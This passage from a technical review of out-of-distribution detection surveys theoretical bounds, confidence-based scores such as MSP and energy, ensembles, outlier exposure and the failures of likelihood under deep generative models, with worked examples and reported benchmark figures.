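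The bound for smooth ID densities is worse, because the cells must shrink as the dimension grows. For a familiar region of diameter 1 in the plane, a density with γ = 1 and C = 10, and a target of 10% error with 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2.4 trillion examples. This is only an upper bound, and probably a loose one, but it is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice.

A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so a guarantee of this kind is useless when applied directly to pixels. The result for finite input spaces could be used for text, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 words.

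The natural reply is to measure distance between features instead of pixels. A neural network converts an image into a vector of features, and the features of familiar images may vary in far fewer directions than the vector has entries. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap is plausible in the feature space of a suitably trained network. Their bound uses the total number of coordinates, but the proof works for any division of the familiar region into M pieces of diameter at most τ. The relevant quantity is therefore the effective dimension of the familiar region, regardless of how much empty space surrounds it.

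That is a real improvement, but the table shows how low the effective dimension has to be. With τ at a tenth of the region's width, even five dimensions would require at least tens of thousands of examples, and possibly billions. A larger gap would greatly reduce that number, but the network may not preserve the gap at all. It learns its features by separating the familiar classes, so it could give a fox almost the same features as a cat even though the photographs differ clearly.

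A stronger assumption about the data's shape can avoid the need for exponentially many samples. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2022) provides a class of provable detectors for Gaussian mixtures, in which the data form several bell-shaped clouds. A single Gaussian in twenty dimensions has 230 parameters, 20 for its centre and 210 for its spread, so estimating it takes far less data than filling 10^20 cells. The guarantee depends on real features having that shape.

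### Learning from the inputs that arrive

Giving the algorithm more information can also reduce the need for geometric assumptions. A deployed system receives a stream of unlabelled inputs, and if some are OOD, the stream contains evidence about what OOD inputs look like. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use that evidence in a method called SAL ("separate and learn").

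1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data, and compute the average gradient of its loss on those data. (The gradient is the direction in which an example would push the network's weights.)
2. For each unlabelled input, compute the gradient as if the classifier's own prediction were correct, and subtract the average from step 1.
3. Find the single direction along which these differences are largest overall, and score each input by its squared component in that direction.
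4. Treat inputs with scores above a threshold T as candidate outliers. The threshold can be one that 95% of ID inputs stay below.
5. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled ID data from the candidates.

The theory assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the weights and that the weights stay within a bounded region. It also assumes that the average gradient on the unlabelled data differs from the average gradient on the ID data by more than some number ζ, for every setting of the weights that performs well on ID data.

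Let R* be the lowest achievable ID loss, β the smoothness constant, p the number of weights, n the number of labelled examples, m the number of unlabelled ones and α the share of OOD inputs among them. With a probability of at least 0.9, the share of familiar inputs that SAL mistakes for outliers is at most

$$\frac{8\beta R^*}{T} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-\alpha)m}}\right)$$

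The share of outliers it misses shrinks towards zero with more data if ζ is at least 2.011√(8βR*) + 1.011√α. Under these conditions, the second classifier's risk exceeds the best achievable risk by at most 9(1−α)LβR*/(αT) plus terms that vanish as the datasets grow, where L is the largest possible loss.

The sample size now depends on the number of weights and no longer grows exponentially with the input dimension. This is much better, but modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and the bound is then of little use. Rare OOD inputs are also a problem. Mixing OOD inputs into the stream at a share α shifts its average gradient by only α times the difference between OOD and ID gradients. When R* is zero, that difference must therefore be at least 1.011/√α, so the minimum becomes ten times as large if OOD inputs become a hundred times rarer.

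Du and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data, and made one in ten of the unlabelled images OOD. SAL's average FPR@95 over five OOD datasets was 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for an earlier method that also used unlabelled data and 42.8% for the best of ten detectors that didn't. The first stage didn't need to be very accurate. When the outliers were images of textures, it missed 30% of them, but the final detector accepted only 5.7% as familiar.

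But in each of these tests, the unlabelled stream contained images from the same OOD dataset as the test. The theorem likewise covers only the OOD distribution that contributed to the stream. SAL can therefore learn to recognise an unfamiliar source that has already started to appear, but neither the tests nor the theorem establishes that it can recognise one that nobody has encountered.

### Whether class labels help

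Labels on the familiar data are another source of information, which most of the theory above does not use. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares features learned with and without them. It models images as points in a network. Two images have a strong link if random cropping, blurring and similar alterations could produce both from the same original, and labels add links between images of the same class. The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths.

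Detection is measured here by the lowest error of any linear classifier that separates in-distribution (ID) features from out-of-distribution (OOD) features. The main theorem shows that labels reduce an upper bound on this error, and that the guaranteed reduction grows as the OOD inputs become more closely linked to the ID inputs. Labels should therefore help most with near-OOD detection. The simplified version of the theorem assumes that, with k features, the k-th singular value of the matrix built without labels is more than k times the next one, which is a demanding condition for the 512 features used in the experiments.

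The experiments with CIFAR-100 fit the prediction. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes, labels raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890. When they were images of street numbers, AUROC was above 0.999 with or without labels. However, these linear classifiers were trained on examples from the same OOD dataset used to test them. When Du and colleagues trained them on an unrelated collection of images instead, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.677 even with labels. Labels still helped, by 12.3 percentage points, but training on unrelated images lowered AUROC by more than labels raised it.

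### Checking the assumptions in advance

A developer who wants to rely on one of these guarantees needs to know that its assumptions hold, preferably before any OOD input arrives. The gap τ, the smoothness of the OOD density and the compatibility condition all concern OOD inputs, so ID data alone can't confirm them. The developer could collect some OOD examples and measure their distance from the training data, but this would show only that the gap exists for those examples, and a single OOD input within τ of a training example would disprove the gap assumption.

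A smaller τ makes the assumption safer but requires many more cells. In twenty dimensions, halving τ multiplies their number by about a million.

Assumptions about the familiar distribution may be easier to test because the developer can sample from it, but a finite sample can't always confirm them. It can miss a narrow gap, and it can't rule out a rare cluster of familiar inputs far from the others. Knowing how the data arise can sometimes show whether an assumption holds. For example, a sensor with a fixed range can only produce bounded readings.

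SAL's main assumption is easier to test. A developer can compare the average gradient of the unlabelled stream with that of the ID data without knowing which inputs are OOD. Du and colleagues report that their conditions on ζ held in practice. However, a developer can't run the test before deployment, because it needs a stream that already contains OOD inputs, and would have to repeat it whenever a new kind of OOD input appeared.

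## The view that a classifier's confidence reveals unfamiliar inputs

Every classifier already computes its confidence in its answer, which could serve as a detection score without extra data, retraining or a second model. The hope is that an unfamiliar input contains less of the evidence the classifier learned to use, so no class gets strong support.

Simple versions of this idea still perform well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the oldest one as a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". Even Li and colleagues, who think the whole approach is misconceived, say it tends to match the best results on newer and harder benchmarks.

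### The maximum softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number for each class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it as the score in their 2016 baseline. They trained ordinary classifiers, then compared the MSP on test images from the familiar dataset with the MSP on images from other datasets or on noise.

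For a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, AUROC for detecting photographs of scenes was 0.95. For a classifier of handwritten digits, it was 0.96 for handwritten characters from other alphabets but 0.85 for typeset letters. Subtler differences were harder to detect. For a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroups, AUROC for detecting posts from five others was 0.75.

The digit classifier also had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.90. A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, so MSP can work as a detection score even where it is badly wrong as a probability.

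ODIN, the detector behind the fast early progress on benchmarks, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, which gives a score S(x; T), and it changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases this score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

It then scores the altered image. At a high temperature, S is approximately 1/K + (z_max − z̄)/(KT), where z̄ is the average logit, so the score mostly measures how far the top logit exceeds the average. The pixel change helps because it can affect familiar images more strongly than unfamiliar ones, according to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*.

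ODIN's early results depended on information that a deployed detector wouldn't have. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original method chose ε from 21 candidates using a validation set that was half OOD, and repeated the search for every OOD dataset. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) instead tuned each detector once, on part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images. ODIN's AUROC was then 0.875, compared with 0.873 for plain MSP, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

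### Scores that keep the size of the logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Two other scores also use their size. The *maximum logit* is simply the largest z_k. The *energy* of an input is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

with T usually set to 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so detectors use −E as the score. Here are all three scores for some invented outputs of the cat-and-dog classifier:

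| Input | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 6 | 9 | 0.95 | 9 | 9.05 |
| Cat and dog together | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.69 |
| Aeroplane | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |

MSP gives the aeroplane and the spaniel the same score, because the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 3 in both cases. It also ranks the photograph of both animals last, although it is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. The other two scores rank the aeroplane last.

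Ambiguity of this kind becomes more common as the number of classes grows. A classifier that distinguishes a hundred dog breeds may split its probability among several of them when shown an ordinary dog. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) found that the maximum logit outperformed MSP on ImageNet and Places365, two large datasets with many overlapping classes, and proposed it as the new baseline for datasets of that scale.

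*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example like the spaniel and the aeroplane. A CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a street number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for textures and street numbers. Energy therefore helped mainly at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, where a few low-confidence answers on those images matter most.

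Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of familiar data. But the usual training loss doesn't require familiar data to have low energy. It depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 100 to both logits for every aeroplane would change the energy but leave the loss on the training data exactly the same. In practice, familiar inputs do tend to have larger logits.

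### Confidence far from the training data

A *ReLU network*, a very common kind of neural network, consists of linear layers separated by units that compute max(0, t). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network's confidence eventually rises as inputs move away from anything in the training set, although one might expect it to fall.

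Suppose each input is a single number, with class A near 0 and class B near 4, and training has produced the logits

$$z_A = \max(0,\, 2-x), \qquad z_B = \max(0,\, x-2)$$

At x = 4, in the middle of class B, the logits are 0 and 2 and the MSP is 0.88. At x = 12, far beyond any training example, the logits are 0 and 10 and the MSP is 0.99995. Judged by MSP, the input at x = 12 is more familiar than every training example of class B, and inputs even further out score higher still.

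The general proof has the same structure:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Within each one, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. A straight ray from the origin can't return to a convex region that it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray. If one class has the highest rate, its lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

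The theorem assumes that no two logits have the same linear part in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Two or more logits then tie for the fastest growth only in a negligible set of directions. No choice of temperature helps, because the top logit's lead keeps growing even when divided by a constant.

The result doesn't always hold for the maximum logit or energy. If every logit falls along the ray and the largest falls most slowly, MSP still approaches 1, but the other two scores eventually fall low enough to flag the input as unfamiliar. In the example above, however, both rise along with MSP.

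Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for handwritten digits. When they forced the results back into the valid pixel range, ordinary classifiers still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them.

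Meinke and Hein replied to the theorem by changing the model. Their classifier has M classes and includes two estimated densities, p(x|i) for familiar inputs and p(x|o) for everything else. It computes

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,i)\,p(x|i) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p(x|o)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\, p(x|o)}$$

where p(y|x, i) is the output of an ordinary network and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. Where the first density dominates, the ordinary output passes through almost unchanged. Where the second dominates, every class gets a probability close to 1/M.

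The densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both mixtures of bell curves, and the curves for unfamiliar inputs must be wider. Far from all the data, the wider curves always dominate because the narrower ones shrink much faster. For the one-dimensional example, we can set λ to 1 and use one curve of each kind, both centred on 2, with a width of 2 for familiar inputs and 4 for unfamiliar ones. The confidence at x = 4 becomes 0.72, and at x = 12 it falls from 0.99995 to 0.5001.

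The formula also limits confidence throughout a ball around a given point. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images for each of five familiar datasets and searched the ball around each image, where their own model's confidence was provably at most 1.1/M. Every ball contained an image that an ordinary network classified with higher confidence than its median confidence on familiar images.

None of this helps much with near-OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Meinke and Hein's model had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.786 for an ordinary network. The theorem guarantees low confidence only beyond a certain distance from the training data, and photographs of new classes are presumably too close for it to apply. Hein and colleagues got a similar result by training networks to have low confidence on noise and on the worst-case images near it. For a CIFAR-10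 classifier, AUROC against street numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981, but against CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.856 to 0.852.

### Disagreement among plausible models

A single network gives one answer even where the training data would have supported several. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. A *Bayesian* neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different network. In both cases, the training data should make the networks agree on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

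This makes it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to label. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is correct. If H is entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and Θ stands for the model's weights, then

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y|x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y|x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

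The last term is the *mutual information* between the label and the weights. Suppose two networks both give a blurred photograph a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. Now suppose one network is certain an aeroplane is a cat and the other is certain it is a dog. Their average is again 50% for each label, so the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. MSP computed from the averaged probabilities would be the same for both images, while mutual information would flag only the aeroplane.

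Ensembles can fail because their networks can all be wrong in the same way. In the one-dimensional example, any network that separates the classes will probably also assign high confidence to B farther to the right, so several such networks would all confidently classify x = 12 as B. Meinke and Hein tested ensembles of five networks, using the confidence of their averaged output. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.882, only slightly above the 0.873 of a single network. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on uniform noise, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.366, far worse than chance, while a single network reached 0.933. The ensemble members had also received adversarial training, so averaging may not have caused that failure.

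The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when training data are scarce, because many different models then fit the data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, used at most 5,000 training images and drew 500 networks for each Bayesian score. When they trained on 5,000 handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs, the entropy of a single network's output gave an AUROC of 0.793, and the entropy of the 500 networks' averaged output gave 0.942. The Bayesian network also classified more accurately, especially with the smallest training sets, which may explain part of its advantage.

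Their CIFAR-10 results, from networks pretrained on ImageNet and again using 5,000 images, fit the theory poorly. Averaging still helped a little, raising AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.827 to 0.834. But mutual information, which is supposed to isolate the epistemic part of uncertainty, reached only 0.784. Against textures it reached 0.564, compared with 0.959 for ordinary entropy. The maximum of the averaged logits performed best in these tests. Li and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain possible.

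### Training on examples of outliers

Developers can also train a classifier to be uncertain. *Outlier exposure* adds a second dataset, D_out, of images that belong to none of the familiar classes, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, u gives every class the same probability, and α is the weight of the second term (in this formula, it isn't the share of OOD inputs). With two classes, an outlier adds a loss of 0.69 if the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%, but 2.31 if it gives either class 99%.

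Outlier exposure produces large gains on benchmarks. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, it reduced MSP's average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 8.5%. A variant that trains the energy to be low on familiar images and high on outliers reduced it to 3.3%. Meinke and Hein found that outlier exposure also improved near-OOD detection, raising AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.873 to 0.953, a far larger gain than any of the methods above achieved without outliers.

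Both teams took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, of which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images before training, but the outliers still came from the same source as the CIFAR-100 images that Meinke and Hein used to test detection. This probably made the test easier than detecting inputs nobody had anticipated.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible solution to the energy version is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar training set from the outlier training set. As with SAL, the result covers only the source that supplied the unfamiliar examples. Outlier exposure also failed in every case in Meinke and Hein's search around noise images, just as ordinary training had.

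Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each. They then tested the networks on photographs of the same classes from other collections and on images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Outlier exposure still improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits.

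A plausible explanation is that a varied set of outliers resembles familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, so training that removes confidence from the outliers may also remove evidence the classifier needs to recognise a dog in a raincoat. The loss of accuracy may depend on the outliers chosen. Li and colleagues also saw lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Meinke and Hein used different outliers and saw the error rate on these images fall from 5.6% to 4.7%, but they did not report accuracy under covariate shift.

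### Confidence scores in recent comparisons

Newer detectors still build on these scores. *TriScore* (2026) combines energy with two other signals. Some classes get larger logits than others on familiar data regardless of the input, so *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison. It covers 22 scores, tested on classifiers for four image datasets, and sorts the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups. On convolutional networks, the standard image architecture of the 2010s, energy and the maximum logit most consistently performed best for near-OOD inputs. Scores based on features did relatively better as inputs became less similar to the training data. On fine-tuned vision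 transformers, a newer architecture, the best-performing scores overall measured how poorly an input's features could be reconstructed from the training data's main directions of variation.

Softmax-based scores, including MSP, were best at a different task, predicting which familiar images the classifier would get wrong. This makes sense because they measure uncertainty about the label. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an earlier medical imaging benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure.

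The advantage of logits over softmax isn't universal either. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier on images from outside its thousand classes. FPR@95 was 77.4% for MSP, 77.8% for energy and 80.4% for the maximum logit. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at that threshold, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy all accepted over 60%. They attribute these failures to the difference between being unsure which label is right and being outside the training distribution.

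## The view that unfamiliar inputs are improbable under a model of the data

A classifier's confidence may depend on very little of the input. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) imagine a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each image. A model of the inputs, by contrast, has to account for every pixel.

Bishop's 1994 method estimates the probability density p(x) of the training inputs and flags any new input whose density falls below a threshold. The rationale is that a classifier probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to be reliable there. The method needs no class labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

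### What a deep generative model estimates

A *deep generative model* is a neural network that learns to produce new examples like its training data. Many such models can also compute the density p(x) that they assign to an input x, or a bound on it. Researchers call this density the input's *likelihood*. These models are trained to maximize the average log p(x) over the training data.

*Autoregressive models*, such as PixelCNN, predict the pixels in a fixed order and multiply the predictions together:

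$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A *normalising flow*, such as Glow, is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same length. Training makes these vectors resemble samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

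A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. Its denoising error gives a bound on log p(x), and its output approximates the *score function*, the gradient of the log density, at each noise level.

Papers usually report results in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

### Street numbers score higher than the training data

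In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on one set of images and computed the likelihood of another.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Street numbers | 2.39 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

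In both cases, the unfamiliar images had the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.08 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical street-number image therefore had about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical photograph.

The whole distribution of street-number likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few outliers didn't cause this. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, another common generative model, behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect only went in one direction, as a model trained on street numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood.

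Choi and colleagues found the same problem independently. Likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 separated photographs from street numbers with an AUROC of 0.075, far worse than chance. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.925 but would also lower the AUROC for random noise from 1 to 0.

Density worked much better on some non-image data. When Choi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on legitimate credit card transactions, its likelihood detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.991 for a classifier trained on examples of fraud.

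### Explanations of the failure

One explanation is that a high-dimensional distribution can produce almost no samples near its point of highest density. A Gaussian with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, is densest at the origin, where its density is about 10^217 times that at a typical sample. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1, so nearly all samples lie about √1000, or 31.6, from the origin. The probability that a sample falls within 25 of the origin is less than 1 in 10^20.

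The *typical set* consists of the inputs whose log density is close to the average. On this account, images of street numbers have a high density but lie outside the typical set, like the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the pixel values of street numbers have roughly the same mean as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance. For a simplified version of Glow, their approximation predicts that street numbers will get a higher likelihood than the photographs, whatever weights training produces. Reducing the contrast of images also raised their likelihood, as the approximation predicts.

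This isn't the whole explanation, because a detector that measures how far an image's vector z is from the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate doesn't work reliably. When Choi and colleagues used a sphere of radius √3072 as the shell, AUROC rose to 0.744 for street numbers but was 0.229 for celebrity faces and 0.123 for small ImageNet images. The familiar photographs weren't on the sphere either, because Glow had mapped them inside it.

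Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on which property of the input we measure. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the point (1, 1, …, 1) is about 31.6 from the origin, so it looks typical by distance and by density. But its coordinates average 1, about 32 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. The origin's coordinates do average 0, but its distance is very atypical.

A different explanation concerns the complexity of the images. Caterini (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, splits the average likelihood of a dataset into two parts. If the images come from a distribution q and the model's density is p, then

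$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the images are, and the KL divergence measures how badly the model fits them. Simple images have low entropy, so a model can assign them a high likelihood even if it fits them poorly.

The figures from Nalisnick and colleagues fit this account. A Glow model trained on images of street numbers needed 2.06 bits per dimension to describe new ones, so the entropy of such images is at most about 2.06. The model trained on photographs needed 2.39 for the same street numbers, so at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image, must come from poor fit. The street numbers still had a higher likelihood than the photographs because they are much simpler. Images of a single constant colour, which are simpler still, took 0.59 bits per dimension.

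Entropy doesn't explain why a model trained on photographs fits street numbers this well. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the fit to the *inductive biases* of flows, the kinds of solution that their architecture and training favour. Each layer of a typical flow uses some pixels to predict the others, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any image, so a flow can predict well without learning what the image shows. A flow trained on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately.

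Kirichenko and colleagues then restricted the networks that make these predictions so they couldn't easily copy local detail. A flow trained on clothing now gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity faces, but street numbers still scored slightly higher than faces. Flows have the capacity to separate such datasets, since they can do so when training explicitly raises the likelihood of one and lowers that of the other.

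Diffusion models have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its denoising error as the score. The model often reconstructed noisy images of textures accurately despite never having trained on them, and the score failed badly at detecting them. The score did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the estimated density. They assume that the relevant OOD inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution. Under that assumption, the true density of an image of a street number is zero, so a high estimate is an error.

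The mistake can involve very little probability. Suppose a model assigned one millionth of its probability to street numbers and the rest to photographs. It would generate a street number only once in a million images on average, and the log-likelihood of each photograph would fall by about a millionth of a bit. The factor of one million would add only 20 bits to a street number's score, or 0.0065 bits per dimension. Based on the Glow figures, street numbers would still score about 2.06 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for photographs. Training on photographs would barely penalise this error, but the detector would fail because it would treat street numbers as more familiar than photographs.

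These explanations are mostly compatible. Inductive biases could determine which errors a model makes, and low entropy could make those errors large when measured in density. The main disagreement is over whether a perfect model would solve the problem.

### Whether a perfect density would be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that describe the input. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, then

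$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Stretching a region lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density, although no information has been gained or lost.

For example, suppose x is a waiting time in minutes with density e^(−x). We could instead record the logarithm of x, or its *cumulative probability*, which is the share of waiting times no longer than x. Here that share is 1 − e^(−x).

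| Waiting time | Density of x | Density of log x | Density of cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 1 |

A wait of 4 minutes looks least familiar in the original units, but a wait of 0.01 minutes looks least familiar on the logarithmic scale. If each wait is expressed as its cumulative probability, the values are uniform between 0 and 1, so every wait has the same density. A typicality test can't flag anything in these coordinates either, because every input has the average log density.

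Le Lan and Dinh prove that transforming one coordinate of a many-dimensional input can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen familiar input and a chosen outlier while leaving the distribution the same. Requiring a model's internal vectors to follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't determine the ranking.

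The argument is weaker if OOD inputs lie outside the support, as Zhang and colleagues assume, because a density of zero stays zero under ordinary changes of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the training images makes the density positive everywhere. Separate supports seem a reasonable assumption for noise-free photographs and street numbers. But deep generative models assign positive density to every input, so in practice a developer has to compare small positive densities, whose order depends on the coordinates.

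An invertible relabelling doesn't change the probability of a discrete input, such as a digital image, but the choice of categories can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues imagine familiar data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a typical dog breed has a probability of 0.0005 and a typical cat breed 0.05. Using a model of breeds to measure familiarity would then make dogs seem 100 times less familiar than cats, which wouldn't help detect an unfamiliar animal such as a fox.

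Li and colleagues point out that detection requires the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But computing the numerator requires a model of the unfamiliar inputs. Bishop's method amounts to assuming that they are spread uniformly over the chosen coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without some assumption about the OOD distribution.

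Ignoring the numerator can also make a better model of the familiar data a worse detector. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The correct density for the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar inputs very badly, but it raises AUROC to 0.921 because it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar.

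They found the same conflict in real data. They modelled the features of ImageNet images with a Gaussian mixture that had one bell curve per class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance, which sets the curves' shape, with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model fit familiar data steadily worse but detected images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes steadily better. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, the worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but AUROC eventually fell as the fit improved. A better likelihood is therefore not reliable evidence of a better detector, although worsening the fit doesn't generally help.

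### Repairs

*Likelihood-ratio* methods subtract the log likelihood under a second, "background" model. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever makes an image easy to predict in general, such as a plain background. The second model can be a network trained on noisy copies of the familiar data, or an image compressor, whose file sizes measure complexity. Performance depends heavily on this choice. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on altered copies of the familiar data fail on certain OOD datasets.

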